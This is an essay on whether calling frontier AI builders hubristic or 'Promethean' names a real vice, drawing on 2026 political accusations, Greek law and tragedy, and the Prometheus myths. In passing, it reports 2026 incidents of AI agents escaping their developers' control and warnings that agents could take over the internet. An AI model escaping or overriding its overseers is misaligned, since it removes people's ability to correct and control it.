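# Hubris, Prometheus and "playing God" as charges against the builders of powerful AI

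## The accusation and the people it is aimed at

Hubris, in modern English, means excessive confidence or pride that leads a person to overreach. People have long accused scientists and inventors of it, usually by invoking a story such as the Greek myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods and gave it to humans, or Mary Shelley's 1818 novel about Victor Frankenstein, a scientist who makes a living creature and loses control of it. A related charge is "playing God", which means taking on a role that supposedly needs more knowledge, power or authority than any human has. Critics now make these charges against the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence. Many of these critics, and many of the people they criticise, believe in neither a god nor a fixed place for humans in the world. This raises the question of whether the critics are still identifying a fault in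 anyone's character or only expressing alarm.

### Two accusations from 2026

In September 2026 US Vice President JD Vance answered AI executives who had asked for regulation: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." He said this on the All-In Podcast, a business and technology show, according to The Tribune's *Don't build "Frankenstein" and then ask for government regulation*. His main target was Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had just called for the industry to slow down and for Washington to coordinate AI controls, including with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google had endorsed the call to slow down.

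Vance argues, roughly, that the executives say they have built something dangerous and want governments to deal with it, when they could stop building it themselves. If it is too late for that, he says, they can make defences and give them to the people who need them. His example was the hacking ability of Anthropic's newest models. He said companies were "desperate" for tools to defend themselves and could not get them. In October he told NBC that AI's creators had let Frankenstein's monster loose and now wanted help from the state, according to 72news.ru's *Вэнс сравнил ажиотаж вокруг ИИ с пандемией коронавируса* (2026), which relayed the remarks from the Russian news agency TASS.

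Vance did not criticise Amodei's motives or his opinion of himself. He said that everyone he knew described Amodei as "very earnest", and added that the concern was not cynical and was not about regulatory capture (when a firm bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance to shut out competitors). His complaint could therefore apply to a sincere and modest person.

Vance may have been less generous than that. The Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* (2026) reports that he also called the industry's pleas for regulation a "Trojan horse", which suggests a hidden purpose somewhere, if not in Amodei. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, treats the vice president's stance as a "half-skeptical act" aimed at Republican politics after Trump. That may be right, but it bears on Vance's character, and his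 accusation could be true even if his reasons for making it were bad.

Vance's charge was also conditional. He took the premise that AI is dangerous from the people he was criticising and did not claim to know it was true. His argument therefore has considerable force against Amodei, who has issued the warnings, but little against a developer who thinks the danger exaggerated. Even entertaining the premise set Vance apart from Donald Trump, who had written that week that AI destroying humanity was a hoax, according to Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te”*, a Romanian report that draws on The Guardian. If Trump is right, Vance's argument gives developers no reason to stop.

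The other accusation came three months earlier, on the same podcast. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, had spent a month reading about Anthropic. He had first suspected regulatory capture, but came to an explanation he found scarier, which he called the "Dr. Frankenstein theory". Business Insider's *VC Bill Gurley Says Anthropic Is Trying to Build an AI God* (2026) quotes him as saying "I don't think they think they're writing software" and "I think they're midwifing a deity here." NDTV quotes Jason Calacanis, an investor and one of the show's hosts, as saying that Anthropic's leaders believe they can create God and so see themselves as "this Prometheus kind of species", which he called "the ultimate level of narcissism and delusion of grandeur".

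Gurley used the same novel as Vance, and Calacanis used the Greek myth, but neither was making Vance's complaint. Vance used "Frankenstein" to mean the creature, and he objected to people making it. Gurley meant the doctor, and his objection was to how the doctor saw his own work. If Anthropic stopped training models tomorrow, Vance would have what he asked for, but Calacanis would not, because a man who closes his company in the belief that he alone was about to create a god is as grandiose as he was the day before. Conversely, an engineer who builds something catastrophic while thinking he is writing ordinary software is doing what Vance says people should stop doing, but nobody could accuse him of delusions of grandeur.

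Some of the evidence for the second accusation is hearsay. Gurley said that he had met people who were "excited about building a species that's superior to humans". This would count for a lot if Anthropic's leaders talk like that, but he did not name anyone. The rest comes mostly from Amodei's 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, which takes its title from a Richard Brautigan poem about humans "all watched over by machines of loving grace". Gurley said of this, "Sounds like overlord to me." In one passage Amodei suggests a possible "capitalist economy of AI systems", in which the systems give resources to humans based on what the systems think is worth rewarding. Gurley took this as the vision of a deity. But Amodei was listing ways an economy might work after powerful AI, and Business Insider notes that the list also included a universal basic income. Describing a possible arrangement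 doesn't show that he wants it, and even wanting it would be very different from thinking that he is making a god. Anthropic had no comment.

At the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder whom Gurley had also mentioned, said that what character to give an AI system was more a question for the humanities, religion, philosophy and "society at large" than for programmers. A grandiose man could say that too, but one wouldn't expect him to, so the remark is some evidence against the accusation.

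A climate reporter at The New Republic thinks that mystical talk about AI is good for business, because it suggests that only Amodei and Altman understand the awesome thing they have made well enough to know how to regulate it. That explanation would make both investors wrong. The reporter writes that "no one should mistake them for philosopher kings building a god" and sees them as rich men selling a product, but allows that Amodei may really believe his own warnings. A salesman doesn't have to believe his own pitch, so to the extent that the talk is salesmanship, the fault is closer to greed or dishonesty than to an inflated self-image.

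### The developers and what they say they are building

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In 2026 the leading ones include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI researchers and makes Claude; and Google DeepMind. The accusers usually mean a handful of leaders, above all Amodei and Altman, rather than the thousands of people who work at these companies. This makes the charge easier to discuss, because it is much clearer what a character flaw would be in a person than in a company.

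These leaders also describe their work as more than ordinary software. Amodei writes of "powerful AI" that could transform science, medicine and the economy. Others speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or surpass human abilities in every area, though people in the field disagree about the exact definition. Superintelligence, which nobody has built, would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The term is loose enough to cause trouble in law, and Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* calls the "superintelligent" AI that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban "vaguely defined".

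The same people also predict that what they are building may go terribly wrong. Amodei has warned of risks that could threaten humanity. In September he said that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to take over the whole internet, a claim that many people doubt. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills every human within ten years at more than 10%. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the company with a similar warning. Gurley found this baffling, because he had never seen a company lead its field while being the loudest critic of what the field does. A developer who has published such a warning cannot claim that he never thought of the danger, which helps his accusers.

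The developers can answer that they have held back models and asked for outside control. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its first Claude model before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that this "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". The company later kept Claude Mythos from the public because the model might expose security holes in other people's software. Amodei told *60 Minutes* in 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with AI companies policing themselves, and he has since proposed that government should be able to block the deployment of models it judges too risky.

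It is hard to know how much credit Anthropic deserves for this. The New Republic compares it with the oil companies that declared support for a global climate agreement in 2015 but kept lobbying against laws they disliked, though it grants that the cases differ. When Anthropic keeps a model with hacking skills out of general release, it can cite that as proof of restraint and care, but Vance, looking at businesses that could not get the tools they wanted, saw a company that creates a danger and then withholds the remedy.

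### Four tests for a vice

So far "hubris" has been standing in for several complaints at once. Sorting them out takes three terms from moral philosophy.

A vice is a settled bad disposition of character. Someone who lies once under pressure has done something wrong but is not a dishonest person unless they are ready to lie whenever it is useful. The disposition is also distinct from its results, so a reckless driver is still reckless even after getting home safely every night for a year.

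A thick concept both describes and evaluates. When we call someone "cruel", we condemn him, but we also describe him as someone who enjoys other people's suffering or is indifferent to it. "Bad" only condemns. "Hubris" seems to be a thick concept, but it may have lost so much of its descriptive meaning over the centuries that it is now little more than a learned way of saying "bad".

Secular ethics is reasoning about how to live and treat others that does not rely on a god's commands, a sacred order of nature or a place assigned to human beings. Religious people can do it too, as long as their arguments can persuade someone who doesn't share their religion.

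If "hubris" is to be a usable charge against an AI developer in that setting, it has to pass four tests:

1. It names a disposition, and not merely an act or an outcome.
2. It says what is bad about that disposition without appeal to a god.
3. It can be told apart from recklessness, negligence and arrogance.
4. It could turn out to be false of a given person.

Vance's remark, "You are building Frankenstein," describes something a person is doing. To accuse that person of a vice under the disposition test, one would have to add something about his character, for instance that he would go on building whatever the evidence showed, or that he habitually leaves others to deal with the dangers he creates. Vance added nothing like this, and he didn't need to, because he was telling people to stop, not judging their character.

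Requiring the charge to make sense without a god is awkward for anyone who talks like Calacanis, because an atheist cannot object that creating God is an offence against God. He can still make a related objection, such as that the builders wildly overestimate their own powers, but then he should say so and show that they do.

A charge of hubris has to be distinguished from the plainer charges of recklessness, negligence and arrogance. A reckless person sees a serious risk and takes it without good enough reason. A negligent person fails to see, or fails to guard against, a risk that a careful person would have dealt with. An arrogant person thinks too highly of himself compared with others and treats them accordingly. If hubris is only one of these under a Greek name, critics would do better to use the plain word, because people know more or less what counts as evidence for it, and courts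 have long practice in judging recklessness and negligence. Hubris can overlap with the other three and still pass the test, provided that it differs from each of them in some cases.

I suspect most readers will find the fourth test the least interesting; it may be the hardest to pass.

Anyone who accuses an AI developer of hubris should be able to describe a developer who builds the same technology without hubris, and say how to recognise that person. Gurley's two theories about why Anthropic warns about its own product show why this matters. On the regulatory-capture theory, the warnings are a trick to hobble competitors, and on the Dr. Frankenstein theory, they are a sign that the company thinks it is making a god. If silence would also have counted against Amodei, as blindness to the danger, then nothing he could say about risk would clear him.

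Passing all four tests would not settle whether anyone should build powerful AI, because people of excellent character can still cause disasters and vain people can avoid them by luck.

### Five things the charge might mean

At least five different faults shelter under the words "hubris", "Prometheus", "Frankenstein" and "playing God".

The oldest form of the charge is insult to others. The Greek word *hybris* covered insolent treatment of other people, or the self-importance behind it. Applied to AI, the charge would be that developers hold the public, workers or users in contempt.

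Another charge is limit-crossing, which means going beyond what human beings are supposedly meant to do, whatever the consequences. Gurley's alarm at a "species that's superior to humans" is partly of this kind. He seems to find the ambition itself frightening, before anyone has explained what harm the new species would do.

A different complaint is that the maker, after creating something, fails to care for it or for the people it may hurt. Someone can make this complaint without objecting to the creation itself. Vance's demand that developers build defences leans toward this complaint, as does his October remark about letting the monster loose.

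Most people today probably take "hubris" to mean overconfidence. An overconfident person is poorly calibrated, the psychologists' term for a mismatch between how sure someone is and how often he is right. A developer might be too sure that AI will transform the world, or too sure that he can keep it under control. The incidents of 2026 in which AI agents escaped their developers' control have made the second possibility hard to dismiss.

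The last is arrogated authority, which means making a decision that binds other people without the standing to make it for them. On September 15th Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, both warned of the unchecked power of tech "oligarchs" at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Their complaint could hold even if the developers were modest, careful and right about everything, because it is about who gave them the decision. Politicians disagree about the remedy. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wants the labs to "self-police", while eight in ten Americans tell pollsters that they support regulation even if it slows innovation, according to Hindustan Times. Amodei partly agrees with his accusers, since one of his stated reasons for wanting regulation is that self-policing leaves enormous power in the hands of a few people, including him.

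## What hubris meant in ancient Greece

Insult is the oldest of those five faults and probably the one people think of least when they call someone hubristic today. But in Athens in the fourth century BC, a man could be tried for *hybris*, usually for violence or sexual abuse. Greek writers also used the word for a state of mind, and classicists have argued for fifty years about whether what a person does to others or what he thinks of himself is more basic. The answer matters to a modern accuser because proving that a man insulted someone is very different from proving that he thinks too highly of himself.

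### Aristotle's definition

The best-known ancient definition of *hybris* is in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, a treatise on persuasion (II.2, 1378b), where he explains anger. He thinks people become angry when someone slights them by treating them as not worth bothering about, and he lists *hybris* as one of three kinds of slight, alongside contempt and spite. Cairns (1996) translates and analyses the definition in *Hybris, Dishonour, and Thinking Big*. Roughly, a man commits *hybris* when he does or says things that bring shame on a victim for his own pleasure, and not to gain anything beyond the act itself.

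Because this definition refers to shame, *hybris* requires an act and a victim, though the act may consist only of words. A man who silently despises his neighbours hasn't committed *hybris* on this definition. A blow counts only if the striker had a certain kind of reason, such as dishonouring the other man or enjoying himself. Aristotle notes that defendants will therefore admit to striking a man but deny *hybris*, just as they will admit to taking something but deny stealing it.

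The words about gain exclude most ordinary crime. A robber who knocks someone down for his purse is not committing *hybris*, because he does it to get the purse. Greek speakers used the word in much the same way. When they said a man acted "not out of *hybris*" but for some further purpose, they were denying that he did it out of sheer badness. Aristotle also excludes retaliation, because the person who commits *hybris* has to start the trouble.

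The pleasure of hubris comes from feeling superior. The offender humiliates his victim to get that pleasure, not as a side effect of pursuing something else.

Aristotle says that words like "*hybris*" and "theft" imply *prohairesis*, a deliberate choice that comes from a settled character. A single act of *hybris* presumably doesn't make someone a *hybristēs*, a person given to *hybris*, but in the full sense the act is one that such a person chooses for its own sake. Cairns takes this to make *hybris* a form of injustice, a greed for more than one's share of honour rather than of money.

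Aristotle also says that the young and the rich are the most prone to hubris. The young are prone to it because they haven't yet met with misfortune, and the rich because they measure everything by money and conclude that they must be excellent in every way. He describes the character of the rich as that of a "lucky fool". People who believe that nothing can go wrong for them feel neither fear nor pity, because both emotions depend on a sense that one could suffer too.

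Aristotle thinks some contempt is justified. He admires the *megalopsychos*, or great-souled man, who is worthy of great things, knows it, and looks down on others with good reason. The *hybristēs* imitates him without having his merit. Anyone who accuses a man of being a *hybristēs* must therefore show both that he thinks himself better than other people and that he is wrong about it, and his defenders can dispute the second point.

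### A punch in the theatre

Athens had a public prosecution for *hybris*, the *graphē hybreōs*, meaning that any citizen in good standing could bring the case, not only the victim. If the jury convicted, it also decided what the offender should pay or suffer. The law covered *hybris* against children, women and men, whether slave or free. The protection of slaves is puzzling if *hybris* is purely an attack on someone's honour, because Athenians gave slaves little or none. It is easier to understand if the Athenians also wanted to punish the offender's arrogance, whoever the victim was.

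The most famous discussion of the law is in *Against Meidias*, a speech by the orator Demosthenes. In about 348 BC Demosthenes was paying for and managing a chorus at the festival of Dionysus. Meidias, a rich man and an old enemy, punched him in the face in the theatre, in front of the crowd. Demosthenes did not hit back, but complained to the Athenian assembly. He used a special procedure for offences at festivals rather than the *hybris* law, but he quoted that law and based much of his case on it.

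Demosthenes' difficulty was that a punch is a small injury. He answered that what angers people is the dishonour, not the blow. A man who strikes another can do things with his posture, look and tone of voice that the victim could hardly describe afterwards, and these turn a blow into *hybris*. Demosthenes reminded the jurors of Euaeon, who had killed a man at a dinner party over a single insulting blow, and whom an earlier jury had convicted by only one vote.

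Meidias's conduct fits most of Aristotle's definition. He shamed Demosthenes in public, started the trouble and, by Demosthenes' account, relished it. It is less clear that he had no further aim, because Demosthenes also accuses him of trying to wreck the chorus's costumes, which suggests that he wanted Demosthenes to lose the competition. A defender of Meidias could have called this an ugly feud between rivals rather than *hybris*. Demosthenes could have replied that Meidias wanted him to lose only because losing would humiliate him.

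He may never have delivered the speech. His rival Aeschines claimed that he dropped the case for money.

The speech doesn't support defining *hybris* as only an act or only an attitude. Nick Fisher, a historian of ancient Greece, has argued that Demosthenes dwells on both Meidias's character and what he did to his victim. *Hubris, ancient and modern* (2026), a review in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review of a new collection of essays, finds the argument convincing. A prosecutor would naturally dwell on both, since he has no reason to leave out anything that might count against the defendant.

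### The dispute among classicists

In his 1992 book *Hybris*, Fisher argued that the essence of *hybris* is committing "acts which deliberately inflict shame and dishonour on others". He accepted that the word sometimes names a state of mind, but understood that state as the wish or tendency to commit such acts. Where a passage seems to have no victim, he thought one could usually identify someone the writer had in mind.

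Douglas MacDowell had argued in *Hybris in Athens* (1976) that *hybris* does not require a victim. He saw it as essentially the self-indulgent enjoyment of surplus energy, which people show when they are young or rich, or have had too much to eat or drink. Some of his best evidence concerns animals and plants. The Greeks spoke of the *hybris* of donkeys and of overfed plants, and Herodotus, the historian of the Persian Wars, describes a sacred white horse whose *hybris* insulted no one but led it to plunge into a river too deep to ford.

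Fisher treats these uses as metaphors, in which a disobedient animal "dishonours" its master by not doing as it should. Cairns agrees that they are metaphors but asks what makes them apt. Disobedience seems a poor explanation for the horse, which was simply too confident that it could cross. Cairns thinks an overfed plant and a spoiled rich man are alike because each has had too much of a good thing and has grown too big.

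MacDowell also had to explain why Aristotle's definition mentions a victim. He argued from the grammar that Aristotle means only that doing what the sentence describes counts as *hybris*, which leaves room for other kinds. Cairns rejects the grammatical argument but thinks cases without an obvious victim didn't occur to Aristotle. Aristotle was writing for people who argue in court and was analysing the causes of anger, and on Cairns's account both subjects require someone who has suffered a wrong.

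Cairns argues that *hybris* is getting one's own claim to honour wrong, and so inevitably getting other people's wrong too. The offender needn't intend to insult anyone. In one Athenian lawsuit, a speaker warns the jurors that if they award the disputed money to Apollodorus, he will behave with *hybris* and spend it on his usual pleasures while his opponent Phormio is left in need. Fisher reads the spending as an affront to Phormio. Cairns agrees that Phormio would be entitled to feel affronted, but thinks it absurd to suppose that Apollodorus would carouse in order to humiliate him. On Cairns's reading, the offence is that Apollodorus isn't thinking about Phormio at all. Cairns finds the same pattern in the *Odyssey*, where the goatherd Melanthius struts about in finery while his master is away.

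This seems the better reading of Apollodorus. It also makes the charge apply much more widely, because people who never think about others are much more common than people who set out to shame them.

The sharpest disagreement is about "thinking big" (*mega phronein*), the Greek phrase for pride or high confidence. Fisher distinguishes it from *hybris* because thinking big can be justified, whereas *hybris* is almost always a term of blame. Cairns replies that two expressions with different meanings can still describe the same thing on a particular occasion. His main example is from Sophocles' *Ajax*, where Menelaus forbids the burial of his enemy Ajax. Menelaus says that Ajax used to be a blazing *hybristēs* and that now it is his own turn to think big. He no doubt means that his pride, unlike Ajax's, is legitimate, but the chorus-leader at once warns him not to become a *hybristēs* himself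 by wronging the dead. Cairns shows that thinking big can be *hybris*, but not that it always is, so a weaker form of Fisher's distinction still holds.

Fisher's and Cairns's views have since moved closer together. In *Hybris in Ancient Greece* (2025), a chapter in the collection that the Bryn Mawr review discusses, Fisher concedes that he underplayed the settled disposition. He still insists that behaviour towards others is equally essential, and that pride or big thoughts are not in themselves *hybris*. In the next chapter, *Lucky Fools* (2025), Cairns says that *hybris* is both a failure to show others the respect they deserve and a way of thinking too much of oneself. He now puts more emphasis on luck, arguing that people who mistake good fortune for merit come to feel immune to changes of fortune and so handle risk badly.

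Accusers often have to speak before any harm occurs, so it matters a great deal whether a hybristic attitude is enough to count as hubris. Some readers may find this much attention to the question excessive, since a person with a hybristic character will probably harm somebody sooner or later.

### Xerxes and the gods

The strongest ancient case for treating *hybris* as an offence against the gods comes from Aeschylus' play *Persians*, first performed in 472 BC. Eight years earlier, King Xerxes of Persia had led a huge army into Greece, crossing the Hellespont, the strait between Asia and Europe, on a bridge of boats. He then lost much of his fleet at the battle of Salamis. In the play, the ghost of his father, Darius, rises from his tomb and explains the disaster.

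Darius begins his verdict (lines 807–831) by saying that the army sacked temples and dishonoured the gods, and will pay for its *hybris* and its godless thoughts. The dead will be a warning to mortals not to think thoughts too big for them, because *hybris* flowers and bears a crop of ruin. He says nobody should despise what he has and throw away great prosperity by coveting more. He adds that Zeus punishes excessive pride, and that Xerxes must stop injuring the gods with his boasting.

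Fisher's 1992 account easily explains why sacking temples is *hybris*, since gods have honour and deliberately wrecking their shrines dishonours them. It has more trouble with the lines about thoughts. Cairns, following the classicist Matthew Dickie, points out that Darius warns against thinking beyond one's station because *hybris* has ruinous results, which makes sense only if such thinking is a form of *hybris*. Fisher allowed that excessive thoughts might be "an element" of *hybris* here, but denied that all such self-assertion is hybristic. Cairns rightly calls this a dangerous concession, because Fisher's theory put the essence of *hybris* in acts.

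MacDowell's account fits the imagery. *Hybris* that flowers and bears fruit sounds much like the overfed plants, and the Persians' trouble starts with having too much. But Darius names the injured party twice, so the speech can't show that *hybris* needs no victim.

Cairns's account explains the most, because it shows how Darius can move from burned temples to arrogant thoughts within a few lines without changing the subject. But Darius mentions the temples first, and Fisher's current view, that *hybris* requires both arrogance and mistreatment, fits the speech nearly as well.

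Neither Fisher nor Cairns treats *hybris* as a specifically religious idea, so the verdict does not depend entirely on the gods' existence. On Cairns's reading, the gods have the same kind of honour as human beings, only much more of it. Claiming to be a god's equal is therefore the same offence that one might commit against a neighbour, but directed at the greatest of superiors. Without the gods, there is one fewer set of victims, and there is no longer the enormous gap in rank that made it so easy to think above one's station.

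Herodotus' account of Xerxes' invasion of Greece suggests how much of the charge of hubris would remain without the gods. His Xerxes wants an empire as wide as the sky of Zeus and believes that a god is guiding Persia's fortunes. Xerxes' uncle Artabanus argues against the plan, partly by warning that the god lets nobody but himself think big. But he also reminds Xerxes that an earlier Persian expedition went wrong, that bridges over great waterways are dangerous, and that small armies sometimes destroy large ones. He later says that the plan increased *hybris*. Fisher took this as a remark about Persian expansion, which dishonours the peoples it conquers. Cairns (2024), in *Húbris, antiga e moderna*, agrees that the invasion ignored the Greeks' claim to independence, but thinks Artabanus was mainly warning Xerxes against believing that past success was earned and bound to continue. The wrong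 to the Greeks and the bad judgement would both remain even if Zeus did not exist.

Cairns also notes that the word Darius uses for Zeus as a stern examiner, *euthunos*, was the title of an Athenian official who audited magistrates at the end of their terms. Athens used these audits, along with fixed terms and shared offices, partly to keep powerful men from *hybris*. Xerxes was an absolute king, so only Zeus could hold him to account.

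### How the modern meaning arose

The word "hubris" entered English in the 1880s from the study of classics, with the meaning most classicists then gave it. They understood *hybris* as an arrogant disposition that offended the gods by exceeding mortal limits and led to *nemesis*, divine retribution. They relied mainly on Greek tragedy, in which proud people are ruined and characters often blame the gods. Someone who had read *Persians* and a summary of the Greek myths, but no Athenian court speeches, could easily have formed the same idea. According to Fisher, the modern sense of hubris as a dangerous overconfidence that leads to downfall comes from this view.

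He first objects that the old view does not explain how the courts treated *hybris*. In many Greek states it was a serious crime, and a man could be guilty of it for beating or raping someone, without offending a god. Gods could be victims of *hybris*, as in *Persians*, but this does not make it a religious offence, any more than temple robbery makes theft one.

The idea that *nemesis* follows *hybris* also has little support in the texts. Herodotus says that *nemesis* from a god struck Croesus, the rich king of Lydia, because Croesus thought himself the happiest of men, but he doesn't accuse him of *hybris* in that passage. The Greeks also explained the fall of fortunate people by the jealousy (*phthonos*) of the gods. On Fisher's reading, this jealousy can strike a man merely for doing well, not as punishment for a crime.

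Cairns accepts much of this, praising Fisher for refuting the idea that *hybris* is fundamentally religious and agreeing that its link with *nemesis* is poorly attested. He disagrees about divine jealousy, arguing that a god who resents a man's success also thinks the man has forgotten the distance between them, so the god always sees an offence. Croesus, he says, shows all the signs of *hybris* even though the word is missing. Cairns may be right about how Greek gods see things, but that doesn't restore the old view, because Croesus would still be guilty of slighting someone, not of breaking a law about what mortals may attempt.

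So the old view was wrong to treat one kind of hubris as the whole concept, but arrogance was part of what the Greeks meant. The *Introduction* (2025) to the new collection maintains that popular appeals to hubris still rest on things Aristotle would have recognised. He would certainly have recognised the leader who mistakes his luck for talent, but he would have been puzzled that people could call the man hubristic without asking whom he had wronged. He might also have been surprised that some modern psychologists and management scholars see a "bright side" to hubris, since the Greeks saw none.

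### What an accuser would have to show

Cairns has found no clear case in ancient Greek of anyone sincerely describing his own conduct as *hybris*. Mirko Canevaro, another contributor to the collection, shows that the Greek elite also used the charge against their social inferiors, for wanting more than their place allowed. If a charge of *hybris* only describes how someone's behaviour looks to the person it annoys, it can never be false. Athenian law dealt with this by making the accuser persuade a jury. Aristotle's definition helps by giving the jury something to look for.

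Suppose that a rich man builds a tower that puts his neighbours' houses in the shade, and that they call it hubris.

If critics of a tower's builder mean only that he has built too high and will come to a bad end, they are using the modern sense of "hubris", which no ancient account supports. They would have to explain what makes a tower too high, apart from the gods' dislike of it. Its collapse wouldn't prove that it was too high, since modest buildings collapse too.

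On MacDowell's account, people who accuse a man of hubris for building a tower would have to show that he built it to revel in having more money than he knew what to do with. They wouldn't need to prove that anyone suffered, but they would then have to explain why revelling is bad and how to tell it from ordinary high spirits.

Fisher would ask more of the accusers, who would need to name the people the builder dishonoured and show that he meant to dishonour them, for instance with a letter in which he looks forward to seeing their reaction when they lose their light. Few accusers will have such a letter. Since Fisher's concession, they should probably add that this is typical of the builder. On Fisher's account, a builder who simply wanted a view is innocent of *hybris*, however much light his neighbours lose.

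On Cairns's account, the neighbours could make their case without the letter. They could point out that the builder never thought to ask them, that he credits his fortune entirely to his own gifts, and that he laughs at engineers who mention the foundations. They would not need to show ill will, but they would need to show that he overrates himself and that he ignored a claim they had. If he is as able as he thinks, and he gave their claims their proper weight before he built, they have no case, even though they have lost some sunlight.

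## What Prometheus did wrong, and to whom

Prometheus plainly took something that belonged to somebody else, whereas the man with the tower may not have wronged his neighbours. But Greek writers disagreed about whom Prometheus wronged, who gained and who suffered. People who accuse inventors often compare them to Prometheus. Mary Shelley subtitled *Frankenstein* "The Modern Prometheus", and Calacanis used the name against Anthropic's leaders. Modern accusers seldom mention which version of the story they have in mind.

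### Hesiod's trickster

The oldest surviving versions of the Prometheus myth are in two poems by Hesiod, from around 700 BC. In one of them, the *Theogony*, gods and mortals are dividing an ox, and Prometheus, one of the Titans, makes two portions. He hides the good meat inside the animal's stomach, covers the bones with shining fat, and invites Zeus to choose. Zeus sees through the trick but takes the bones anyway, and in his anger he withholds fire from human beings. Prometheus steals it and carries it to them in a hollow fennel stalk. Zeus then chains him up and sends an eagle to eat his liver, which grows back every night.

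Humans seem to have had fire before Zeus took it away. The translation in Toronto Metropolitan University's *Myths of the Greek and Roman Gods* has Prometheus "stealing back" the fire. So Hesiod's Prometheus is undoing a punishment rather than introducing a new technology.

Prometheus wronged Zeus by injuring his standing. Hesiod says that Zeus was angry because Prometheus "matched himself in wit" with him. This is recognisable as *hybris* on Cairns's account, since Prometheus claims equality with a superior. The offence does not depend on what people might do with fire.

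Human beings get the meat and the fire, but they also pay. In Hesiod's *Works and Days* Zeus tells Prometheus that the fire will be "a great plague to you yourself and to men that shall be". He laughs, and has the other gods make Pandora, the first woman. Prometheus had warned his brother Epimetheus never to accept a present from Zeus. Epimetheus accepts her, and understands only afterwards. Pandora takes the lid off a jar and lets out sickness and misery, leaving only Hope inside. Until then people had lived without disease or hard work. (Hesiod counts women themselves as part of the punishment, which is one reason not to borrow his moral outlook wholesale.)

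A critic can fault this Prometheus without taking Zeus's side. Prometheus knew enough about Zeus to warn his brother, so he could have guessed that Zeus would take revenge on the people Prometheus was helping. Someone who provokes a violent man, knowing that the man may turn on bystanders, deserves some of the blame, even if the man deserves most of it.

In Hesiod, though, the fire itself harms nobody. The diseases are Zeus's revenge, so without him nothing connects the theft to the suffering. A critic who uses the story as a warning about technology today has to replace Zeus with another source of harm, such as accidents or misuse, and then show that the technology is likely to lead to it, since Hesiod's story offers no evidence for that.

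### The benefactor and the tyrant

The tragedy *Prometheus Bound*, probably from the fifth century BC, is traditionally attributed to Aeschylus, though modern scholars usually attribute it to an unknown playwright. In the play, Zeus has just seized power and plans to destroy the human race and make a new one. Only Prometheus opposes him. Prometheus also gives people fire and teaches them to build houses, tell the seasons by the stars, count, write, yoke animals, sail, mix medicines and read omens. He says they lived underground like ants before that.

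In this version, human beings owe Prometheus their survival, and he bears nearly all the punishment. Hephaestus, the god of fire, has a grievance against Prometheus for stealing fire, which was his special privilege. But he pities him and hates having to chain him to the rock.

Early in *Prometheus Bound*, Zeus's enforcer, Power, tells the chained Prometheus to go on being insolent now, and to go on robbing the gods for the sake of creatures who live for a day. The Greek verb for "being insolent" is related to *hybris*. The speech fits well with Canevaro's point that the Greek elite used the charge of *hybris* against inferiors who wanted too much. Prometheus later uses the same verb against Hermes, Zeus's messenger. Another god, Oceanus, describes Zeus as a harsh monarch who is "accountable to no one", whereas in *Persians* Zeus was the auditor who holds an arrogant king to account.

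Prometheus's friends complain about him, as tyrants do. Oceanus blames his boastful talk and tells him to know himself, and the chorus, who weep for him and finally choose to share his fate, think he honours mortals too much. He gives them some grounds. He claims credit for every human art. He announces that no suffering can take him by surprise, and then admits that he hadn't expected a punishment like this one. He also says that he "erred" of his own free will, although the Greek verb can simply mean missing a mark. A fair reader could find him vain and overconfident about his own safety, and still think he was right to save the human race.

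His gift of "blind hopes" is harder to defend. He planted them in people before he gave them fire, to stop them from foreseeing their deaths. The chorus calls this a great benefit, and perhaps it was, because people who could see their deaths coming might never build a house. But they had no say in it. If someone today handed out a powerful new tool and also made its users less able to see how things might end, most of us would want to know why.

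Hesiod and the playwright agree that Prometheus stole fire and that Zeus tortured him for it. In Hesiod, the theft leaves people worse off than they were before the quarrel, and the lesson is that nobody outwits Zeus. In the play, people would have been extinct or living in caves without Prometheus, and the audience can conclude that Zeus is at fault. Anyone who calls an inventor "Promethean" can therefore cite a Greek poet whether they mean it as an insult or a compliment.

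### What Prometheus could not steal

The third version, in Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, is about what people lacked after the theft. Protagoras is a sophist, a paid teacher of argument and public life. When Socrates doubts that anyone can teach virtue, Protagoras offers to answer with a fable or a plain exposition, and chooses the fable because he thinks it will be more agreeable.

In his fable the gods have made the animals and leave two brothers to equip them. Epimetheus persuades Prometheus to let him hand out the abilities and to check his work afterwards. He gives some creatures speed, others strength, hooves or thick fur, and has nothing left for human beings, who are naked and unarmed. Prometheus finds this out on the day they are due to emerge from the earth. In desperation he steals fire and skill in the crafts from the workshop that Hephaestus and Athena share. He cannot get civic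 wisdom, the ability to live together under rules, because Zeus keeps it in a guarded citadel.

People then invent speech, houses, clothes and farming, but they live scattered, and wild animals kill them. When they gather in cities for safety, they wrong one another, scatter again and go on dying. Zeus fears that the whole race will perish, so he sends Hermes to bring them *aidōs* (respect or shame) and *dikē* (right or justice). Hermes asks whether to give these to a few specialists, as with medicine. Zeus tells him to give them to everyone, because cities cannot exist if only a few have them. He also orders death for anyone who cannot share in them.

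Prometheus steals the crafts from Hephaestus and Athena and is later tried for theft, but Protagoras says little about this. Humans nearly die out because they wrong each other, and Zeus, the tyrant in the play, here rescues them.

Even without the gods, Protagoras's story implies that people acquired technical power before they acquired the capacity to govern it. He would presumably not have minded leaving the gods out, since he was notorious for saying that he could not know whether they exist. Unlike the moral of Hesiod's story, this claim could turn out to be false of a particular technology. One could check by looking at what the technology lets people do to each other and whether laws, habits or institutions restrain them adequately.

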